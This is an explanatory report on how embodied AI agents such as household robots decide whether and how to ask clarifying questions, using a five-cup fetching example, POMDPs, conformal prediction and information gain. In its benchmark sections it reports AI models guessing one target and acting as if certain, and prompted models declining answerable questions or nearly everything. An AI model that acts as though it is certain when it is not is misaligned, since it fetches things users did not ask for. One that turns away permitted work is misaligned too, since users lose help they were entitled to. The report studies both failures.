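# Clarifying questions by embodied AI agents, and the cost of asking

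## When an instruction fits more than one object

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a household robot. People instruct these agents in ordinary language, which leaves out details. The agent can then guess, look around for more evidence, or ask the user a clarifying question, which is one whose answer helps identify the object or action the user has in mind. A question can prevent a mistake, but it also takes the user's time.

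In the example used throughout, a user tells a robot, "Bring the cup." A red, a white and a green cup stand on the kitchen counter, and another red and another green cup stand on the table. All five cups are candidates because each fits the instruction. The one the user wants is the target, and the other four are distractors. Colour alone identifies the target only if it is the white cup, location alone never does, and the two together always do. The cups come from Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), who built a simulated fetching task around scenes like this one in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*.

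The robot can understand the sentence perfectly and still not know which cup to pick up, because only the user knows which one they meant. Better hearing or a larger vocabulary would not help.

### What the agent can and cannot see

Much of this research uses simulators, programs that render rooms as camera images and move a virtual robot through them. A simulator holds a complete record of the scene, including the position of every cup and, in a task like this one, which cup is the target. The parts of that record the agent cannot see are called privileged information. A second program, the simulated user, often uses this information to answer the agent's questions in place of a person.

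The meaning of a result depends heavily on how much of the record the agent receives. Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, criticise earlier environments for giving agents a list of every object in the scene, or a command that locates any object of a named category. A robot in a real kitchen has no such command. In their environment, the agent starts with a list of the furniture, which a real robot could have from an earlier scan of the home, and must find the objects from camera images.

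An agent in that position works under partial observability, meaning it sees only part of its surroundings and must move to see more. From the kitchen door, the robot might see the three cups on the counter and nothing on the table. It would then count three candidates, and nothing in the image would show that the count was wrong. The robot lacks both kinds of information that *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) distinguishes: what lies outside its current view, which it can get by moving, and the user's preference, which it cannot get by looking.

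An episode is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to success, failure or timeout. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has seen and heard to its next action. In recent systems the policy is often a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. That text can name an action ("go to the table") or be a question. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a numerical reward scores what the agent does and better-scoring actions become more likely.

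### A question as one action among others

Researchers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set out the framework for AI researchers, drawing on earlier work in operations research. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how actions change the state, the reward for each action in each state, the possible observations, and how likely each observation is. The agent never sees the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and revises it after each action and observation.

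In the kitchen, the state includes the positions of the robot and the cups, as well as which cup the user wants, which is hidden from the robot. Once the robot has found all five cups, and if nothing favours any of them, it assigns each a probability of one fifth. Asking a question is an action, and the answer is an observation that the robot uses to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The new probability of each cup is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of hearing that answer if that cup were the target. If the robot asks "Is it red?" and the user truthfully says no, the probability of each of the two red cups drops to zero, and that of each of the other three rises from one fifth to one third.

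In *INVIGORATE*, a system for a robot that picks objects out of clutter, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) model a question as an action that changes the robot's belief but not the state of the world. The answer enters the model as a "linguistic observation" alongside the visual ones. Kaelbling and colleagues had already noted that stopping to ask may still delay a robot's arrival or use up energy. Their framework does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, so the robot compares a question, a few steps towards the table and a grasp by their expected reward.

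In *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues describe a robot that could hand over an item or point at one and ask "this one?". It earned 10 points for handing over the right item, and lost 12.5 for a wrong item and 6 for each question. Applied to the five cups, these rewards give a random pick an average score of −8, since it is right one time in five. If the user always answers truthfully, pointing at cups in turn until only one possibility remains takes 2.8 questions on average and always ends with the right cup, for an average score of −6.8. Asking scores slightly better here, but a slightly larger penalty per question would reverse the result. Whitney and colleagues based the rewards on the number of seconds each action takes, then tuned them in simulation and a small pilot study.

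Earlier models also included a cost for asking humans questions. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes one in which the robot gets information only by asking a human, who reveals the complete state of the world at a cost. A later extension made the human's answers unreliable, and another model let the robot ask about a single object. *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012) placed the uncertainty in the task itself, treating what the person wants done as a set of hidden variables. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), a recent system for finding objects from speech and gesture, labels objects "target" or "distractor" according to the person's intent, regardless of the object's category. The five cups need labels of this kind because they all belong to the same category.

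Zhang and colleagues tested the approach on a real robot in 100 cases across ten cluttered scenes, with an experimenter answering the robot's questions truthfully. Their system retrieved the right object in 83% of cases, compared with 68% for a baseline that chose the most probable object, and it asked an average of 0.65 questions per case. When they removed its ability to ask, its success rate fell by about 17 percentage points, mostly because the robot grasped the wrong object.

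Many newer agents still use a POMDP to describe the problem but skip the explicit probability calculations. The policy of Mi and colleagues, for instance, carries forward a short written summary of what it has done so far. It doesn't keep a probability for each candidate, so it has no readily available measure of the agent's uncertainty.

### Other things an instruction can lack

"Bring the cup" is an ambiguous reference because several objects fit the words. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) generates such instructions by using a bare category, a relative or subjective attribute, or a loose spatial relation. In this kitchen, examples would be "the cup", "the nice cup" and "the cup near the wall".

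An instruction can also identify the object but leave out another parameter. "Put the cup away" may make clear which cup is meant but not where it goes. In *VagueBench* (2026), an agent in a simulated kitchen correctly followed an instruction to wash a cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter. When "in the sink" was removed, the agent used a similar object, such as the faucet, in place of the sink. Most people would not call the shorter instruction ambiguous. The agent lacked common sense about washing vegetables, so a question would only have annoyed the user.

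An instruction can also rest on a false premise, as when the user asks for the cup and there is no cup. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (*The Yes-Man Syndrome*, 2026) instead call an absent object a "missing referent" and keep "false premise" for requests whose goal already holds, like turning off a monitor that is off. In either case the robot should report the problem, since asking "which one?" would make no sense.

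Lastly, the agent may know what it is looking for and not know how to get there. It then needs route help.

From here on, this report focuses mainly on ambiguous reference, the gap that current models are most likely to overlook. Yeke and colleagues gave six vision-language models photographs paired with instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The models held back on 41.3% of the instructions that named an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that fit several objects.

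The first of two complications is that sometimes any cup will do. *GG-Nav* (2026) tests a single agent on two navigation tasks, one in which reaching any object of the named category counts as success and another in which only the intended object counts. The instruction "find the chair" could belong to either task. A benchmark's rules specify which objects count, but a robot in a home has to work out whether the user cares which chair it finds.

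The user may also not have decided yet. In an example from Mi and colleagues, a user asks for some snacks from the dining table, and the agent finds bread and two different donuts and asks which the user would prefer. The user may have wanted the white donut all along, or may have formed a preference only on hearing the options, in which case there was no target until the agent asked. The five-cup scene leaves out this possibility because the user has a cup in mind from the start and does not switch to another.

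### From "where do I go?" to "which one do you mean?"

*Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) is an early study of a robot that asks its user questions. Eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory from a handheld computer. When the robot could not judge a situation, it sent a question, such as "Can I drive through?", with a picture from its forward camera. It needed the user's perception and judgement, not clarification of what the user wanted.

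Some volunteers lost patience with the robot's questions. Because battery voltage fluctuates during driving, the robot sometimes asked the same question about power several times, and one volunteer compared the messages to spam. Another grew tired of answering and ignored the robot until it refused to move. A third, when asked for a temperature limit, set it very high to avoid being bothered again. Fong and colleagues concluded that human help is a limited resource and that a robot that asks too often will lose it. They also suggested measuring the information in each exchange in bits, to help decide when a question is worth asking. The evidence comes from interviews with and observation of eight people. Some of the questions were triggered by fake sensor readings, and the study did not measure whether the dialogue improved the driving.

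When navigation in simulated buildings became popular in the late 2010s, the first questions agents asked were requests for directions. In *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018), Nguyen, Dey and colleagues sent an agent to find an object, such as a towel in the kitchen. A lost agent could call an advisor, up to a fixed number of times, for directions such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". Finding any towel in the kitchen counted as success, so the agent had no reason to ask which one. In *Just Ask* (2019), Chi, Eric and colleagues gave their agent a single message, "I am lost, please help me!", which the simulated user answered with the next step on the shortest path. Each request carried a negative reward. With about one question per episode, success rose by at least 15%.

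Tabletop robots were asking which object a user meant before navigation agents were. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes how the robot of Whitney and colleagues hovered its gripper over an item and asked "this one?", but only when uncertain. Every item lay on one table in front of the robot, at a known position. Later agents asked about the target while still searching for it. In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024), an agent moves through an unknown building and may ask a user open-ended questions about the target. The paper assumes that the user knows every detail of the object and answers truthfully. *ProCompNav* (2026) collects the candidates first and then asks its questions in one run, to interrupt the user less.

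Some recent agents still ask for directions. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) lets the simulated user give spatial hints but forbids coordinates and direct commands, so that the agent still has to navigate for itself. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines three kinds of question in one agent: what the target looks like, which way to go, and whether the object in view is the right one. The agent succeeded in 25.4% of episodes, up from 20.2% for the best earlier system that could hold a dialogue, so finding a particular object in an unfamiliar house remains hard even for an agent that can ask for help.

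### Four decisions

An agent facing the five cups has to decide whether to ask. If the user always drinks from the white cup, or would be happy with any of them, a question wastes time.

If the agent does ask, it has to choose a question. With five possible cups, "Is it the white one?" will probably get a no, which leaves four, whereas "Is it on the counter?" leaves two or three whatever the answer.

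The agent also has to decide when to ask and when to look first. Suppose the robot at the kitchen door can see only the counter. It asks what colour the cup is, and the user says green. The robot sees only one green cup and takes it. Although the user answered correctly, the robot takes the wrong cup half the time, because there is another green cup on the table. If it had looked at the table first, it would have known to ask about location as well.

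The robot also has to decide when to stop asking. Suppose the two green cups remain and are equally likely. Under the rewards used by Whitney and colleagues, guessing yields −1.25 on average, while asking one more question, getting a truthful answer and picking up the right cup yields 4, so the robot should ask. If a gesture from the user makes one cup more likely, the expected reward for guessing rises. Once the probability of that cup exceeds about 73%, the robot does better to pick it up without asking again.

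## Recognising that a question is needed

A robot can make two errors in deciding whether to ask a question. It can guess what an ambiguous instruction means, such as "bring the cup" when there are five cups, or it can ask about an instruction that was already clear. A robot can avoid the first error by always asking and the second by never asking, so a test that counts only one of them is a poor measure of how well the robot recognises ambiguity.

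The balance also depends on how often people are unclear. Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration*, collected instructions in a Minecraft-like block-building world. One worker built something for a minute and described the steps. A second worker either followed the description or marked it unclear and asked a question, such as which colour to use or which of several blocks to remove. The second workers marked 1,056 of 8,136 instructions (13%) as unclear. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch videos of indoor scenes and write 500 questions for a robot. About 32% lacked something the robot would need, though this count included matters of taste and questions that required opening a box.

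Mohanty and colleagues also trained models to predict which instructions need clarification. They measured success by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged instructions that were unclear with the share of unclear instructions that the model flagged. A model that read only the instruction scored 0.732, and adding a written description of the blocks already in place raised this to 0.761. The wording alone was enough to identify most of the unclear cases, perhaps because many of them lacked a colour or a number. "Bring the cup" has no such gap, but whether it is clear depends on how many cups are in the kitchen, so the robot has to take the scene into account.

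### Checking whether repeated answers agree

*CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) sorts instructions into clear, ambiguous and infeasible. The right category depends on the robot as well as the words. If a user says "he looks tired, can you help him?", a cooking robot can make coffee, a cleaning robot can do nothing useful, and a massage robot needs more information.

Park and colleagues first check whether a language model keeps choosing the same action. They give the model the instruction, a list of the objects in the scene and a few worked examples, and it writes an action such as picking up a named object. They do this 15 times, each time with a new random selection of examples and a new order of objects. These changes should make little difference if the instruction is clear. If it is ambiguous, the model's choice of object tends to vary with the examples or the order.

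To measure disagreement between the answers, the method converts each object name into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together. It then averages the distances between all pairs of answers. In the paper's example, three runs of "pick a block" produce a yellow, a red and a blue block, and the distances between them are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, an average of about 2.2. The method classes an instruction as uncertain if the average is above a set threshold.

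A second prompt then describes the robot and its possible actions and asks the model whether the robot can do the task. If the model answers no, the system labels the instruction infeasible. If the model answers yes, the system labels the instruction ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the user. Once the user replies, the whole procedure starts again with the reply added to the prompt.

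With the five cups, different runs would probably name different colours, and the robot would ask. Suppose the user replies "a red one". Two red cups remain, but if both appear in the object list as "red cup", every run will give the same answer. The distance between identical names is zero, so the robot would take one of the two without asking where the right one is.

The threshold also leads to needless questions. Park and colleagues set it at the 80th percentile of the values for clear instructions, so about one clear instruction in five will exceed it. In a home where 13 of every 100 instructions are ambiguous, as in the block-building data, about 17 of the 87 clear ones would go on to the second prompt. Since the robot can carry out most clear instructions, most of those 17 would lead to a needless question. Needless questions could then outnumber useful ones even if the method caught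 all 13 ambiguous instructions. If 32% of instructions were ambiguous, the rate Wu and colleagues found, there would be about 14 needless questions and up to 32 useful ones per 100 instructions.

Park and colleagues tested the method on 5,222 instructions for cooking, cleaning and massage robots, most of them written by GPT-3.5 and checked by people. With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the method put 71% of the instructions in the right category, compared with 53% when asking the model directly for the category. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 56% and 38%. Random guessing would get about 33% right.

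In some failures, the robot guessed without asking. When told to "cook something delicious for me", the model chose bacon so consistently that the disagreement was only 0.59, well below the threshold of 1.24, and the robot picked up the bacon. The model's answers can agree because it favours one option, even when the user has expressed no preference. The opposite failure occurs when the robot has to search for an object it has not yet seen. Its plans vary because the object's location is unknown, but the method treats this as ambiguity in the instruction, so the robot asks the user. A robot at the kitchen door that cannot see the table could easily make this mistake.

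### Setting a threshold from past cases

A language model's stated confidence is often wrong, so a rule such as "ask if confidence is below 80%" cannot guarantee a particular error rate for the robot. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a system called KnowNo. The language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

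KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases whose right answers are known:

1. Collect N scenarios, along with the action the user intended in each. They should come from the same mix of scenarios that the robot will meet later.
2. Give each scenario a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means the model did badly.
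3. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
4. In a new scene, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option survives, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the user.

Suppose that in nine past scenarios the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are then 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.30.

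For simplicity, each of the five cups now has its own letter. The model assigns 0.42 to the white cup, 0.33 to the red cup on the counter, and 0.12, 0.07 and 0.06 to the others. Only the first two reach the threshold of 0.30, so the robot asks the user to choose between them. If the model had assigned 0.75 to the white cup, no other cup could have reached 0.30, and the robot would have fetched the white one without asking. A stricter error rate of 10% lowers the threshold to 0.10, which three cups meet. An error rate of 5% would require a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot would have to keep every option. Ren and colleagues used 400 past scenarios.

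The method works because the score of a new scenario from the same mix is equally likely to take any rank among the old scores. In the example, the new score has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight of ten, and when it is, the method keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. If the user then answers correctly, the robot chooses the right action at least 80% of the time.

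The example has a weakness when the model considers the cups equally likely. If it assigns 0.20 to each, none reaches 0.30 and no option survives. This is why the rule is to ask unless exactly one option survives, rather than only when several do. But the robot would have no cups to offer, and in Ren and colleagues' procedure the user stops the robot when the right option is missing from the list.

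The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so success on the ambiguous ones can fall below 80%. If 13% of instructions are ambiguous, a robot that carries out every clear instruction correctly and guesses wrong on every ambiguous one is still right 87% of the time, which would meet the 85% target that Ren and colleagues set in several of their experiments. Anyone concerned about robots guessing instead of asking would need to calibrate and test on ambiguous instructions separately.

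The guarantee can fail if the scenarios change, for instance when a robot calibrated in one home moves to another with different habits. It also assumes that the user answers truthfully and that the text given to the model lists the relevant objects. If the robot has seen only the counter, its options will not include the cups on the table. The guarantee also does not cover errors in carrying out a plan, such as dropping a cup. In trials with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, the system settled on a correct plan 87% of the time, just above its 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

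The robot in those trials asked for help in 67% of cases. A high rate was to be expected because many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, and a simpler method with the same planning accuracy asked in 81%. With Ren and colleagues' method, a worse language model leads to more questions instead of more mistakes. When they replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, planning accuracy stayed at 87% but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases.

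For tasks with several steps, one method scores each past task by the model's lowest confidence at any step, then applies the resulting threshold to every step of new tasks. A robot arm using this method to sort food by a person's preferences had a target success rate of 75% and succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. It asked at least one question in 92% of the trials, and would have succeeded in 38% without help.

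### Comparing what the robot sees with what it knows

CLARA and KnowNo start from a description of the scene, which a robot exploring an unfamiliar building does not yet have. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* introduces AIUTA, a method for this situation. It runs whenever the robot detects an object of the requested category and determines whether the robot asks the user, moves on or stops.

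AIUTA first builds a reliable description of the object without involving the user. A vision-language model describes the camera image, and a language model uses this description to generate questions about missing details, such as what a picture on the wall shows. The language model then checks the details with questions like "Is the cup red?", which the vision-language model must answer with yes, no or "I don't know". Finally, the language model removes the details that remain uncertain.

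AIUTA calculates the uncertainty of an answer from the probabilities that the vision-language model assigns to the three replies. It divides their entropy, H = −Σ p log p, by the largest possible value, log 3, to get u = H / log 3. u is 0 when all the probability is on one reply and 1 when the three are equally likely. AIUTA treats an answer as certain if u is at most 0.75, the cut-off that worked best in trials.

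Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give u = 0.36, which counts as certain, while 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.94, which counts as uncertain. But an even split between yes and no on whether the cup is red, with zero probability on "I don't know", gives log 2 / log 3 = 0.63, which also counts as certain. In a test on 502 questions about images, the entropy measure scored 21.1, only slightly above the next best method's 20.5, on a scale that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

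The language model then scores how well the description matches what the user has said so far. If the score is below 5, the robot skips the object and keeps exploring. If the score is 7 or above, the robot decides it has found the target and stops. If the score is in between, the robot asks the user a question and adds the answer to its list of facts, for up to four rounds of questions.

In the kitchen, the robot might come to the red cup on the counter first. It has been told only that the user wants a cup, so the score could fall in the middle, and the robot asks what colour the cup is. When the user says green, the robot can skip both red cups and the white one without asking about them. The green cup on the counter matches everything the robot has been told, so it may stop there, even though the target could be the green cup on the table. AIUTA compares one object at a time with the known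 facts and does not check whether another object would fit them equally well.

An ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes) tested AIUTA's two main components, the self-questioning and the rule for skipping poor matches.

| Self-questioning | Skips poor matches | Success rate | Questions per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 9.21% | 3.57 |
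| No | Yes | 8.55% | 2.69 |
| Yes | No | 9.87% | 4.60 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.47% | 1.68 |

Neither component helped much alone. Skipping without self-questioning saved questions but slightly lowered the success rate, probably because the robot dismissed some objects based on faulty descriptions. Together, the two components raised the success rate by about five percentage points and cut the number of questions by more than half. That count covers only successful episodes, so it excludes the more than 85% of episodes in which the full system failed.

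### How often models notice ambiguity unaided

All three methods add components around a model, and recent benchmarks suggest that models need them. The six models that Yeke and colleagues tested in May 2026 almost never held back, even to ask for clarification, on instructions that fit several objects, such as "move the wooden block to the edge of the table" when several blocks were in view. GPT-5.4 held back on none of the 420 instructions of this kind.

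Wu and colleagues found much the same in December 2025, using questions instead of commands. Their benchmark pairs 1,636 answerable questions about indoor scenes with 1,636 that an agent should decline to answer, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" when there are several white cabinets. The table shows the share of questions with ambiguous references that each model declined to answer.

| Commands, May 2026 | Held back | Questions, December 2025 | Held back |
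|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1.4% | GPT-5 | 3.7% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 1.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.8% | GPT-4o | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.0% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.6% |
| | | Humans | 88.6% |

Newer models may do better, but the table contains no evidence that general progress solves the problem, since GPT-5.4 did worse than some much older and smaller models. When Yeke and colleagues examined GPT-5.4's failures across all types of faulty instruction, the most common was to pick one plausible target and carry on as if the choice were certain.

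More reasoning did not help much either. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 14.2% of all the faulty instructions with reasoning turned off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. Among the 420 instructions that fit several objects, the number it held back on rose from two to seven, a change too small to mean much. Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B declined 21.7% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 31.3% for the standard version.

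A related benchmark, *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models ask for a better view. It gave 22 models images of objects that were too unclear to identify, such as an object hidden behind blocks. The models could name the object, give up or request a change, such as moving the blocks. Average accuracy was 79.8% when the objects were clearly visible and 17.5% when the models had to request help first, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, never asked anyone to move the blocks.

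Some models requested help more often, but they may not have understood why they needed it. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with absurd ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. One older model, LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna, chose the useful requests 37% of the time and the absurd ones 49%. Counting a model's questions is therefore not enough to show that it recognises what it is missing.

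### When caution goes too far

Models hold back much more often when told that they may. Yeke and colleagues added a list of situations that call for holding back to the prompt and retested two models on 1,000 instructions. GPT-5.4 Mini went from holding back on 15.4% of the instructions to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview went from 18.2% to 90.8%. But every instruction in their benchmark is one that the robot should not simply carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how many needless questions the new prompt would cause.

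Half of the questions in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are answerable, so it can show whether a prompt makes a model decline too often. A similar prompt raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined from 28.6% to 75.9%. But the model also declined more answerable questions. The share of declined questions that really were unanswerable fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and the model's overall accuracy in telling the two kinds apart stayed at about 60%. With a more detailed prompt, an agent that explored the building declined almost everything, and its share of correct answers fell from 51.8% to 23.6%. GPT-5.4 Mini might handle such a prompt better than these older systems, but only a test that includes clear instructions could show this.

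Training on examples greatly improved scores, but the models learned to rely on the wording of the questions instead of the scene. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an F1 of 86.1% at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When Wu and colleagues trained it with random images in place of the right ones, it still reached 85.5%. A simple classifier that used only the words in each question reached 85.8%. Words like "who" tend to appear in unanswerable questions, so the models could score well without using the images. This shortcut would be useless for "bring the cup", where the words are the same whether there is one cup or five. A benchmark could rule it out by using the same instruction in both clear and ambiguous scenes.

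Short instructions can also cause a model to fail when they are clear enough that no question is needed. *VagueBench* contains 1,303 pairs of instructions, each made up of a detailed version and a shorter one that three reviewers agreed was still unambiguous. Two older models did worse with the shorter versions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 43.5% to 28.4%. On a real robot arm, shortening "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" to "put the earphones on the table" reduced successes from five in ten trials to one.

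The benchmark's results matter for any method that relies on a model's own uncertainty, although the benchmark does not measure whether agents ask questions. A model may be uncertain about a short instruction because it cannot work out the steps, even though a person would find the request clear. CLARA would detect this uncertainty as disagreement between runs, and KnowNo as low confidence, so either system could ask the user to clarify an unambiguous instruction.

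## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that has to ask about the five cups must still choose a question. "Is it on the counter?", "Is it the white one?" and "What colour is it?" would all help, but they rule out different numbers of cups. Information theory lets the robot compare the questions before the user answers.

### Measuring a question in bits

Entropy, which AIUTA uses to measure doubt about a model's answer, can also measure doubt about which cup is the target. In bits, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the target. Entropy is 1 bit when two cups are equally likely and 0 when one cup is certain to be the target. For n equally likely candidates it is log₂ n, so the five cups start at log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

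The information gain of a question is the amount by which the robot expects the answer to reduce the entropy:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

The answer to "Is it on the counter?" is yes with probability 3/5, which leaves three cups (1.58 bits of uncertainty), and no with probability 2/5, which leaves two cups (1 bit). The average is 1.35 bits, so the gain is 2.32 − 1.35 = 0.97 bits. The same calculation gives the other gains, assuming the user answers truthfully.

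| Question | Cups left after each possible answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the white one?" | 1 or 4 | 0.72 bits |
| "Is it on the counter?" | 3 or 2 | 0.97 bits |
| "What colour is it?" | 2, 2 or 1 | 1.52 bits |

A yes/no question can provide at most 1 bit of information, and it reaches that maximum only if both answers are equally likely. The colour question provides more because it has three possible answers.

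The ranking changes with the odds, and when one option is much likelier than the others, it is worth asking about directly. Suppose the user often drinks from the white cup, so the robot gives it a probability of 60% and each of the others 10%. The robot now gains 0.97 bits by asking "Is it the white one?" and only 0.72 by asking "Is it on the counter?", which reverses the earlier ranking.

With equal odds, the robot can find the right cup using this tree of yes/no questions:

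1. Ask "Is it on the counter?"
2. If not, ask "Is it red?" The answer settles which of the two cups on the table it is.
3. If it is on the counter, ask "Is it the white one?" A yes ends the search.
4. If it is not the white one, ask "Is it red?" to decide between the last two.

Three of the cups take two questions and the other two take three, an average of 12/5 = 2.4. No other tree has a lower average. Two yes/no questions have only four combinations of answers, so if every cup takes at least two questions, at most three cups can be identified after two, and the remaining two share a combination. Those two need a third question, so the total is at least 12. If the first question identifies one cup, the total is at least 1 + 4 × 3 = 13, because the other four need at least two more questions each on average.

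By comparison, pointing at the cups in turn takes 2.8 questions on average. Asking for the colour and then, if necessary, the location takes 1.8, since colour alone identifies only the white cup. These averages ignore that some questions are harder to answer than others.

### How robots came to choose their questions

The robot in *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, 2012) estimated which parts of a command it was least sure about and asked about those, with questions like "What does the word 'box' refer to?" Deits and colleagues developed the idea in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog* (2013), where the robot chose the question it expected to reduce its entropy the most. It always asked straight after the command and did not consider whether a later moment would be better.

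Shridhar and Hsu (2018), in *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction*, moved from questions about words to questions about objects. Their system, INGRESS, writes a description of each object in the camera image and keeps the objects whose descriptions fit the instruction. If several remain, it picks the description that differs most from the others and asks, for example, "Do you mean this red cup?" while the robot's arm points at it. If no description is distinctive enough, as with two red cups, a second neural network describes where the object is instead. The user can answer yes or no, or add a correction such as "no, the red cup on the right".

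Shridhar and Hsu compared INGRESS with a robot that pointed at objects in turn, asked "do you mean this object?" and accepted only yes or no. Sixteen people took part in 160 trials, with about three possible objects in each. INGRESS averaged 1.16 questions and the pointing robot 1.91. Participants chose their target only after the robot had asked about another object, so its first guess was always wrong. The study therefore measured how quickly people could correct the robot, which favoured INGRESS because only its group could say what the correct object was.

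INVIGORATE, the clutter-picking system introduced earlier, also asks about one candidate at a time. It describes an object by its relation to something else ("Do you mean the cup on top?") because clutter may hide the object's shape or colour. To choose between asking and grasping, it searches up to three steps ahead through the possible questions and answers. The search considers only yes or no answers, so it underestimates how much a fuller reply such as "No, the left one" could help, although the system does use the extra words once the user has said them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the robot's memory of earlier images and answers, it asked more questions than any other version they tested.

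In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022), the robot chooses between two forms of question. It can ask about colour or location and name the likely options ("what is the color of your target, red or green?"), or it can point at the likeliest object and ask "do you mean this one?" The robot gains 1 point for grasping the right object and loses 1 for grasping a wrong one. It also loses 0.1 for asking about an attribute and 0.3 for pointing, which takes longer. It searches three steps ahead for the action with the highest expected return.

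With the five cups and truthful answers, guessing would score −0.6 on average, pointing at cups in turn would score 0.16, and asking about colour and then location would score 0.82. The robot should therefore ask about an attribute first, and point only when colour and location cannot tell the objects apart.

Yang and colleagues compared methods in 70 trials on a real robot, with eight to ten objects on a table and deliberately ambiguous instructions.

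| How the robot asked | Right object, out of 70 | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 32 | – |
| Described the likeliest object | 52 | 3.84 |
| Picked an attribute or pointing question at random | 55 | 3.74 |
| Planned ahead, pointing only | 57 | 3.20 |
| Planned ahead, describing one object at a time | 60 | 2.69 |
| Planned ahead, attributes and pointing | 64 | 2.03 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from asking any questions at all. Random questions raised the robot's total of correct objects from 32 to 55. Careful selection added nine more and needed nearly two fewer questions per trial. The best two methods differed by only four trials, which could be chance. They ranked in the same order in a larger test on about 1,500 photographs, where the best method got 92.7% correct and the runner-up 87.4%.

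In the photograph test, users also had to answer an average of 1.42 questions from the robot even when their instructions were already clear. These questions raised accuracy from 85.5% to 98.9% because they made up for the robot's own mistakes in matching words to objects.

SeeAsk, the system in *Towards Open-World Interactive Disambiguation for Robotic Grasping* (2023), uses large pre-trained vision-language models, so neither the objects nor the user's words have to come from a fixed list. It succeeded more often than earlier systems and asked more informative questions. Liu and Yang later adapted two of its strategies as baselines for a real robot: confirming the most likely object, and splitting the candidates by an attribute visible from the starting position. Each found the right object in seven of nine scenes and failed in the other two, where the object was outside the camera's view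 and a different question would not have helped.

### Confirm one, split the group or ask openly

Confirming one candidate at a time is simple, and a yes is unlikely to be misunderstood. It works badly when there are many similar objects and none is more likely than the rest, since each no removes only one of them. It can also lead a robot to ignore useful answers. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, a user asked for medicine and the robot asked about one package by its appearance. The user replied by naming the medicine they wanted, a digestive aid. The robot repeated its question and moved on only when the user said yes.

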